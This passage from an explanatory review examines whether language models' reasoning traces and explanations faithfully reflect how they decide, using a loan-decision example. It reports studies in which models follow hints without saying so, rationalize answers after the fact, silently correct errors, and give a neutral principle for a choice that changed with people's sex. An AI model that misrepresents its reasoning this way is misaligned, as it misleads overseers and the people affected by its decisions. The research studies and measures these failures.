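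A correct answer after a planted error doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace, since it may have noticed the mistake and fixed it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries into silent ones and explicit corrections. It classed between 4 and 89 percent of them as silent, depending on how they worded its instructions. The wording doesn't affect their main result, because the share of errors that reached the answer did not depend on it.

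In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88 percent of the time, both in judging whether film reviews were positive and in grade-school mathematics. For GPT-5.4, it changed the answer 0.1 percent of the time on the film reviews and 8.8 percent on the mathematics. OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning traces of both models private, so the deleted sentences must have come from text it does release.

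Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, answered 2 percent of the mathematics questions correctly when told to reply at once and 96 percent when it wrote out its steps. Yet deleting any single step changed only 1.4 percent of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to write something but no particular sentence is essential.

GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews has been called decorative, but the steps may instead repeat one another. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to a negative verdict, and any one of them was enough to produce it. If one step is deleted, the model can still reach the same verdict from the other four or from the review itself.

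Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation, but their argument doesn't rule it out. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time, so a rate of 0.1 percent would require at least a thousand routes. However, their inequality sets a maximum for *k*, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to bring the rate down to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. Their test can show that a sentence matters, as it did for most of o4-mini's sentences, but a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

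Deleting the whole trace is a flawed test of faithfulness too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one known to be more faithful than the other, by how much their answers shifted when the trace was removed. The more faithful model's answers shifted less, when they should have shifted more.

### Reading the answer inside the network

When the developer releases the model, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations at a given point while it is still writing.

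In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activations. They compared the probes with a language model that read the same unfinished trace and had to say which answer, if any, the trace had reached. They also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On general-knowledge questions, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the language model reading the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and improved gradually as the trace went on.

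One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B over 90 percent from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and worked through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 general-knowledge traces, the probe stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout.

In other traces, the model changed its answer. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence reached 90 percent for an option that was right for an older version. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. High probe confidence at one point therefore doesn't prove that the model's answer is final. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were also about twice as frequent, per step, in traces where the probe's confidence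 had not been high throughout. This suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues could not find a consistent link between when a passage appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The leading answer changes for a while and then becomes stable, often in a single step. The text after that point doesn't change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy.

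In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its answer before it starts writing its reasoning. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. From these they calculated a direction, the average for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average for "no". They then compared the activations for new questions with this direction and scored how well the match separated "yes" answers from "no" answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The scores were at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which writing out the reasoning generally helped most.

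To test whether this direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally large change in a random direction did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to match the new answer. In one case, a model that had previously got the facts right wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them.

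These reversals don't quite show that the models' answers were fixed before they wrote their reasoning. Cox and colleagues changed the activations at every token of the trace, so the change may have worked partly through the text. On the anachronism questions, the original answer had been readable in advance and the models barely needed the trace to find it. Yet when the researchers replaced correct traces with misleading ones, more than half of each model's answers reversed, which shows that a model can follow bad reasoning even when it can do without its own.

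Probes can also pick up an influence that readers miss. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe, applied before a model had written any of its trace, predicted whether the model would use a hint. The probe did as well as a language model that read the whole trace. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activations behind each token of a trace into words and train a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. Anthropic's warning that such translations can be false applies here too.

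### Contradictions without a hint

In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, without the planted hints that might cause it in hint tests. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. One answer should be yes and the other no, but models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time.

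The arguments can't both reflect what determined the answers, because a consistent comparison would have produced opposite answers. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards yes or towards no on certain kinds of question and produce reasoning to fit. They found such pairs 13 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 percent of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model acknowledged a quarter of its hints, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

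Barez and colleagues also describe a model that calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got the wrong perimeter, but the model got the right one, so it must have done part of the calculation outside those steps.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It is easy to accept that a trace isn't necessary, because the lender could find out how the March scoring model treated the woman's application by rerunning it, even though the model wrote no reasoning. The claim that a trace isn't sufficient is controversial, because many of the papers they reviewed present a model as interpretable based on its trace alone.

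For a trace to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require that its steps be sound reasoning by the standards of the field, that the answer depend on those steps, and that the steps include all the relevant causes. They allow, however, that a useful trace need not match the internal computation item by item. The evidence from hints suggests that traces can fail the third requirement, and silent corrections suggest that they can fail the first two.

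For the second requirement, they suggest replacing a statement in the trace with its opposite and treating the statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. This check is too strict when more than one reason would be enough on its own to settle the decision. In Arunkumar's housing example, the family's home and its assets were each enough for a refusal. Reversing the statement about either one would not change the refusal, so the check would dismiss both of the actual reasons. Reversing statements in combination works better, though the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the trace.

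Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare two maps of the same trace. One shows which earlier steps each step logically needs, and the other shows how much the model relied on earlier steps when it wrote each one. A trace is unfaithful to the extent that the model relied on steps it didn't logically need. On mathematical and other multi-step problems, mismatches between the trace and the final answer were associated with greater uncertainty, but had little consistent connection with whether the answer was right. The lender could therefore learn very little about whether its agent's traces are faithful from a record of correct decisions.

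Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using reasoning traces for communication, but check them by changing the input, the text or the activations before relying on them as explanations.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answer that much of the evidence comes from hint tests, which count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and any account of them in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out, so an omission does not show that the rest of the account is false.

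A standard hint test on three small models rated at least 80 percent of the traces unfaithful. Researchers then applied other tests to the traces that had failed. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases for one model given the professor hint, and usually in less than 20 percent for the other two. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether it still gave the same answer without writing any reasoning. For the same model, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is generous because one such step is enough for the whole trace to pass.

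Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write up to 128 traces for each question. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint, given that *c* of *n* traces did:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90 percent at 16 traces for Google's gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. It barely rose with hints hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares next to an option. Zaman and Srivastava take a chance that rises with more traces as a sign of incompleteness, and one that stays flat as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

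But the curve rises for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace has a one in ten chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81 percent. Such a mention would show that the model can mention the hint, but not that the nine in ten traces without it are fair summaries. The lender also has only one trace on file for October, and the other 15 would come from new runs.

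Their last argument is stronger. They used mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through changes to the trace. Part of the hint's influence went through the trace even when the trace never mentioned the hint. In the loan case, the branch note might lead the agent to write at length about the woman's irregular overtime, and that passage might then lead to the refusal. The passage would be a cause of the decision, so it would be wrong to call it a rationalization.

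How useful such a trace is depends on who reads it. A developer could learn that the agent treats overtime as unreliable income, which is true and useful. The woman would learn that her overtime counted against her, and might spend a year looking for a job with regular hours. The trace omits that an employee's note had recommended refusing her, and that the agent would have rated the same payslips more favorably without it. This omission harms her as much as a false statement would.

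### When a model needs its trace

METR argued in a 2025 article that reasoning traces may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness". A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the trace often doesn't mention the hint. METR replaced such hints with clues that took several steps to decipher. To use a clue, a model had to work it out in the trace, where a reader could see it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites this article and work by Scott Emmons and colleagues for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

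The other kinds of test also suggest that models depend more on their written reasoning when questions are harder. Errors planted in Gemma's reasoning carried through to its answers more often on harder questions. Probes of DeepSeek-R1 found the answer later on graduate-level science, and the small models' answers were hardest to detect in advance on logical deduction. Difficulty depends on the model, so a better model may need its trace less for the same task. When Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, the largest reached its answer earliest. The main exception is o4-mini, whose answers depended on its written steps even for simple film reviews.

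Nobody ran these tests on loan applications, which, unlike exam questions, have no agreed right answer. The closest experiment may be one by Basu and Chakraborty, who wrote film reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence of reasoning changed three models' verdicts 28 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 18 percent when the review had a single signal. An application with a good income and an old default also has conflicting signals, so the agent may have relied on some of what it wrote about them.

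By contrast, the agent can follow the branch note's instruction, "Recommend refusal", without working anything out, so METR's argument gives no reason to expect the agent to mention the note. To check whether the note affected the decision, someone at the lender would have to find it in the decision record's list of documents the agent read, then run the application again without it.

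## Can people learn from a reasoning trace how the model works?

Even if the trace that the lender's agent wrote in October was perfectly faithful, the woman could misread it. If she reads that the loan is high relative to her income, she has to guess what the agent counts as high, whether that sentence mattered more than a later one about her old default, and whether the agent would also object to $11,000. She will probably fill these gaps with her own idea of how a loan officer thinks.

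Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of the model because anyone who ran them would get exactly its outputs, but which people can't read. A trace is in ordinary language, so people can read it easily and may not notice when they have misunderstood it.

### Which sentence led to which?

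In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while correctly solving 15 grade-school math problems. They picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, they concluded that the target depended on the deleted sentence. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and they used only the clear cases. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result.

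They turned 50 of these cases into multiple-choice questions. Each showed a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Deleting one of the four had changed the target, and deleting any of the others had not. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence. One question concerned James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The model has to work out how far he runs in total. Its trace includes these sentences:

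| Option | Sentence in the trace |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A proposal to start by understanding the components |

The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the crucial sentence, the model would have started on what to find first. The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the figure.

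The 80 participants had to have a university degree and could earn bonuses for high scores. On average, they answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent and the worst 12 percent. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer over a question.

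Combining the participants' answers helped only a little. At least half of the participants chose the same option on 25 of the questions. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority choices as 42 percent, but its results section gives 40 percent. The 40 percent figure must be right, since it equals 10 of the 25 questions, while 42 percent would be 10.5.

Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent on Qwen's, where guessing would have scored about 25 percent. So participants must have been drawn to sentences in Qwen's traces that seemed important but made no difference when deleted.

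### What deleting a sentence measures

These scores don't show that people misunderstood the reasoning. Someone who asks what led to "Each sprint is 60 meters" usually wants to know where the 60 came from, and sentence B, which restates the figure, is a reasonable answer. The deletion test instead finds whichever sentences change the model's next sentence when they are removed. Deleting B has little effect because the figure is still in the problem. Sentence C contains no information about James, but it sets a slow pace, and without it the model moves on sooner.

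In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out the total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Asked which earlier sentence led to this question, participants most often chose the one that calculated the discounted price. The correct answer was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." When Levy and colleagues deleted those words, the model went straight to its conclusion. In a problem about a dance class, most participants chose correctly, but the deletion appears to have changed only the method of calculation: the model began multiplying 16 by 0.25 instead of dividing it by 4.

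Deletion also misses the importance of sentences whose content appears elsewhere, as do Basu and Chakraborty's tests. It can exaggerate a sentence's importance too, because a trivial change earlier in the text may decide between two nearly tied continuations, even without random sampling.

Still, the wording of the question doesn't explain the participants' poor results. The instructions told them to look for the sentence whose absence would make the AI write something significantly different, and they had a hint about what it would write. They were bad at predicting how the model would respond to a small change in its text. But the experiment tested only the next sentence, not whether they could identify what determined the model's final answer.

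In the glasses problem, whether the model stopped to ask "Wait, is that right?" depended on a filler phrase at the start. A reader would naturally think that something in the calculation had raised a doubt. So if the lender's agent writes that it should double-check the credit file, an auditor can't assume that something in the file prompted the check.

### Finding mistakes in a trace

A loan officer may not need to know how the sentences in a trace influenced one another, as long as the trace helps reveal a bad decision. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with 50 participants and six formats. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual research and logic problems in every format, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the traces, such as a wrong sum or a premise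 that contradicted the problem. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem.

| Format | Chose it as their favorite | Reported an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
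| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The last column counts only participants who correctly identified the step containing the error, so the share who noticed that something was wrong may be higher. Plain step-by-step reasoning produced the best results on both measures. With the favorite format, a plan followed by a solution, participants found the error only 57.1 percent of the time.

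Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them. The table supports this for the plan format, but with 22 percent of the 50 participants against 26 percent, step-by-step reasoning was only two votes behind. Participants also had some insight into what helped. More of them named the series of smaller problems as best for locating errors than any other format, and it came second on that measure. Its weakness was false alarms, but each participant judged each format on only one problem, so the rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent probably represent two mistakes in 26 judgments and five in 24, and a gap that small could be chance. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent is much harder to explain by chance.

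On a separate problem, participants had to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. They often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was lowest for the template format, so adding structure to a trace doesn't necessarily make its key step easier to see.

Finding a planted error requires understanding the problem and the text, but not the model. A teacher can mark a student's algebra without knowing how the student thinks. That understanding may be enough for a loan officer if the mistake is in the text. But if the agent followed a branch employee's note without mentioning it, the officer could check every line and find nothing wrong.

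### Turning a trace into a picture

Long traces are also hard to get through. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on math questions. The paper's tool, ReTrace, uses a language model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarize each one. Readers can view the phases as blocks or as a timeline, and click a phase to see the original text.

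Eighteen people each studied three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text and two as pictures (blocks and a timeline). They summarized the model's strategy better with either picture, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. Their median error in estimating how much of the trace was checking fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but the pictures displayed that share. The pictures didn't make them faster or better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. All but one preferred a picture to plain text. With so few people and traces, the study is best treated as a promising pilot.

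Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace accurately represents the model's underlying process. This matters for one of their questions, which asked when the model became confident in its answer. Thirteen people answered correctly with the blocks, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline. Four people using the pictures chose a much earlier point, when the model first solved the problem. That didn't match the reference answer, which came from the text, but it may have been closer to when the model actually became confident. Boppana and colleagues probed DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and could often predict its final answer long before the text reached a conclusion.

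### Traces that only look like reasoning

A trace might also improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each trace described a valid search. Models trained on correct traces still wrote invalid ones before giving correct routes. The researchers trained other models on traces from different mazes, so the traces didn't describe the problem being solved. These models found routes about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

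In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained language models on several kinds of reasoning trace and asked 100 people to rate how easy the traces were to interpret. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces improved the models' answers the most, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

The maze experiment shows that a correct answer after a page of plausible steps is not evidence that the steps describe how the model found it. It doesn't show that the words in a large language model's trace are meaningless. The maze models had never learned a language, and nothing in their training tied a step to its usual meaning unless that improved their routes. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which words do have their usual meanings. Jia and Mu's experiment with planted errors also showed that the content of such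 a model's trace can affect its answer, at least on hard problems. We therefore can't infer from the maze experiment how often a lender's agent writes steps that have no effect on its decision.

### Predicting what the model will do

The most direct way to test whether people have learned something about a model is to have them predict its answers to new questions. This measures simulatability, called counterfactual simulatability when the new questions are variations on the one the model explained. Researchers can run the test without determining what happened inside the model.

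Chen and colleagues were the first to apply the test to explanations that language models write freely. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave a wrong impression of how GPT-4 would answer the next question.

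They turned this idea into a procedure:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Asked whether eagles can fly, for example, it says yes, because all birds can fly.
2. Another language model writes new questions that the explanation seems to settle, such as whether penguins can fly.
3. People work out what the explanation implies about each new question. They discard the question if it implies nothing.
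4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers count how often it gives the answer that people expected.

An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers as expected. If it answers six of eight as expected, precision is 75 percent. Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question scores low on generality, even if every prediction is right.

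People can disagree about what an explanation implies. Given a model's explanation that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, some people thought they could infer how the model would answer whether turtles outlive sharks, since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told participants to treat the task as logical implication, and to use their own general knowledge only where the explanation left a gap.

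On multi-step yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Whether the models wrote their reasoning before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A lender that used customers' preferences to improve its agent's explanations would therefore have no reason to expect people to predict the agent's decisions more accurately.

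Many people would guess, without reading anything a model wrote, that it thinks pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca. Chen and colleagues did not compare the figure of around 80 percent with predictions made without the explanations, so it doesn't show what the explanations added.

### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison with 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

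The explanations made people much more confident and, at best, slightly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Across the 700 follow-up questions, that is about 15 more correct predictions, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of it could also come from having a second look at the question.

The result depended on how the follow-up questions were written. Accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent when the researchers added a relevant fact to the original question, but fell from 56 to 54 percent when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-ups. Notes from the participants help explain the difference. Participants did well when the explanation included a rule they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes they abandoned a correct prediction because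 of an explanation. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves, although their evidence for human readers is weak. A newer model than GPT-4 might apply its stated rules more consistently. But the rise in confidence depends on readers as well as on the model, and there is no obvious reason why more polished explanations would raise confidence less.

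### When another model makes the predictions

Testing people is slow, so most recent experiments use language models as the predictors. In the same study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of this improvement may come from the models declining to guess less often, an option the people didn't have. When people and a model made predictions about the same answers, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a good substitute for people, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied, rather than predicting what a model would do. Results from model predictors show how much useful information an explanation contains, but not whether a person would extract it.

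The largest of these experiments had the most favorable results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks resembled a loan decision: the model read a short profile and judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The follow-up was usually a real profile from the same data that differed in one or two respects. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to it, with and without the explanation.

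Explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right 80 percent of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 86 percent would be a gain of 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30 percent. By this measure, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusions as the explanations written for users.

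No explanation could have reached 100 percent, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of treating a single run as conclusive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by running them repeatedly. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 percent, while the model's own explanations scored 35.6 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

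Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the follow-up wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This should worry a lender, because the model gave a neutral principle for a decision that changed with people's sex. In the income task, however, misleading explanations became more common with changes to education and occupation, but not with changes to sex, race or age.

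### Information about the model or about the task?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. For example, an explanation that lists chest pain during exercise as a sign of heart disease may help a predictor simply by providing information about heart disease. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked almost as well. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Google's Gemma 3 family.

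Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference was consistent across all five model families, so it is probably real, but it makes up only 5 to 12 percent of the gain. A model that knew the question and the answer, but had no access to how the first model had reached that answer, could provide the rest.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) find a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the accuracy of these predictions.

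| What the predictor received | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Traces had a large advantage, but much of it came from information about the passage. Llama's trace added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. Some traces also nearly revealed the answer. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the trace already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office.

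The prose result is relevant to the March refusal because lenders may want a language model to turn attributions into readable letters, as Pratama and Tseng did. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a rigid template that quoted the most influential sentence helped the predictor far more than a fluent paraphrase of the attributions did.

If the October trace helps the woman predict that the agent would approve $11,000, it doesn't matter to her whether she learned about this agent or only about how lending generally works. An auditor who wants to know how this particular agent decides has to distinguish the two, which requires a stricter comparison. Loan officers could predict the agent's decisions on new applications after seeing no trace, the agent's own trace, or a trace from another model that reached the same decision. If they did equally well with either trace, the agent's own trace would have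 taught them about lending but nothing specific to the agent.

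## Do explanations of predictive models help people judge when to follow them?

In March, a loan officer could have overruled the scoring model that put the woman's chance of default at 41 percent. Suppose the lender had shown the officer the model's feature attributions next to the score. The officer needs help telling the model's good advice from its bad advice. Attributions might make officers trust the model more, but more trust is not useful to the lender in itself, because an officer who trusts the model more is less likely to step in when it is wrong about someone.

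Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A person is calibrated when their confidence in a system matches how often it is right. A trust questionnaire alone measures none of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Interventions such as explanations improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

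### How a useless explanation can raise accuracy

In a hypothetical example, loan officers either approve or refuse each loan, and only one choice is correct. They accept 70 percent of the model's right advice and 70 percent of its wrong advice. After the lender adds explanations, both rates rise to 85 percent. The table shows how often the officers make the correct choice.

| How often the model is right | Officers' accuracy at 70% acceptance | Officers' accuracy at 85% acceptance |
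|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | 43% |

In the top row, the model gives correct advice on 80 applications out of 100. Officers who accept 70 percent of it get 56 of those right. They also reject 30 percent of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, which adds 6, for a total of 62. At 85 percent acceptance the sum is 68 plus 3, or 71. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, and officers accept a share *r* of its correct advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

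*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

The officers' discernment, the difference between *r* and *w*, is zero in every cell of the table, so they could do equally well by tossing a weighted coin. The explanations raised accuracy in the top row only because the model was usually right.

Now suppose a better explanation leaves acceptance of correct advice at 70 percent but cuts acceptance of wrong advice to 40 percent. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the officers' accuracy is 68 percent. They score lower than officers whose explanations only made them more compliant, even though they learned something about when the model fails. With a model that is right half the time, the same explanation would raise their accuracy from 50 to 65 percent.

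Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formally separate following the AI in the wrong cases from following it too often or too rarely. They count how often a person goes with the AI when the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who goes with the AI equally often, but in the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage over the person. Any gap between the two scores comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. If the ideal decision-maker could score higher still by following the AI more often or less often, that further gap comes from the person relying on it too little or too much.

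Outcomes can also be a poor way to judge whether someone was right to rely on a model. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe two identical loan applications. An AI advises that each borrower is unlikely to default, and the loan officer follows the advice both times. One borrower repays and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, the officer was right to rely on the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, though the officer had the same information in both. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what they know at the time.

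### A model that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model helps people use its advice. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a simple linear model, like the ones LIME fits.

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and they saw either its formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model predicted the same rounded prices, so the groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed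 what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so by this measure they understood it best. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following the model would have helped, because its estimates were more accurate than theirs.

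The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, they got similar results.

The third experiment suggests a reason. Participants gave an estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout. To test this, the researchers showed some participants in a fourth experiment a note pointing out the unusual apartments. With the note, the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartments.

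Unfaithful explanations did not cause these results, because the participants saw the model itself. Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models in high-stakes decisions may still be sound, since auditors and developers can take their time examining such a model. But a loan officer who is given a readable formula may not catch its mistakes.

### Explanations that persuade

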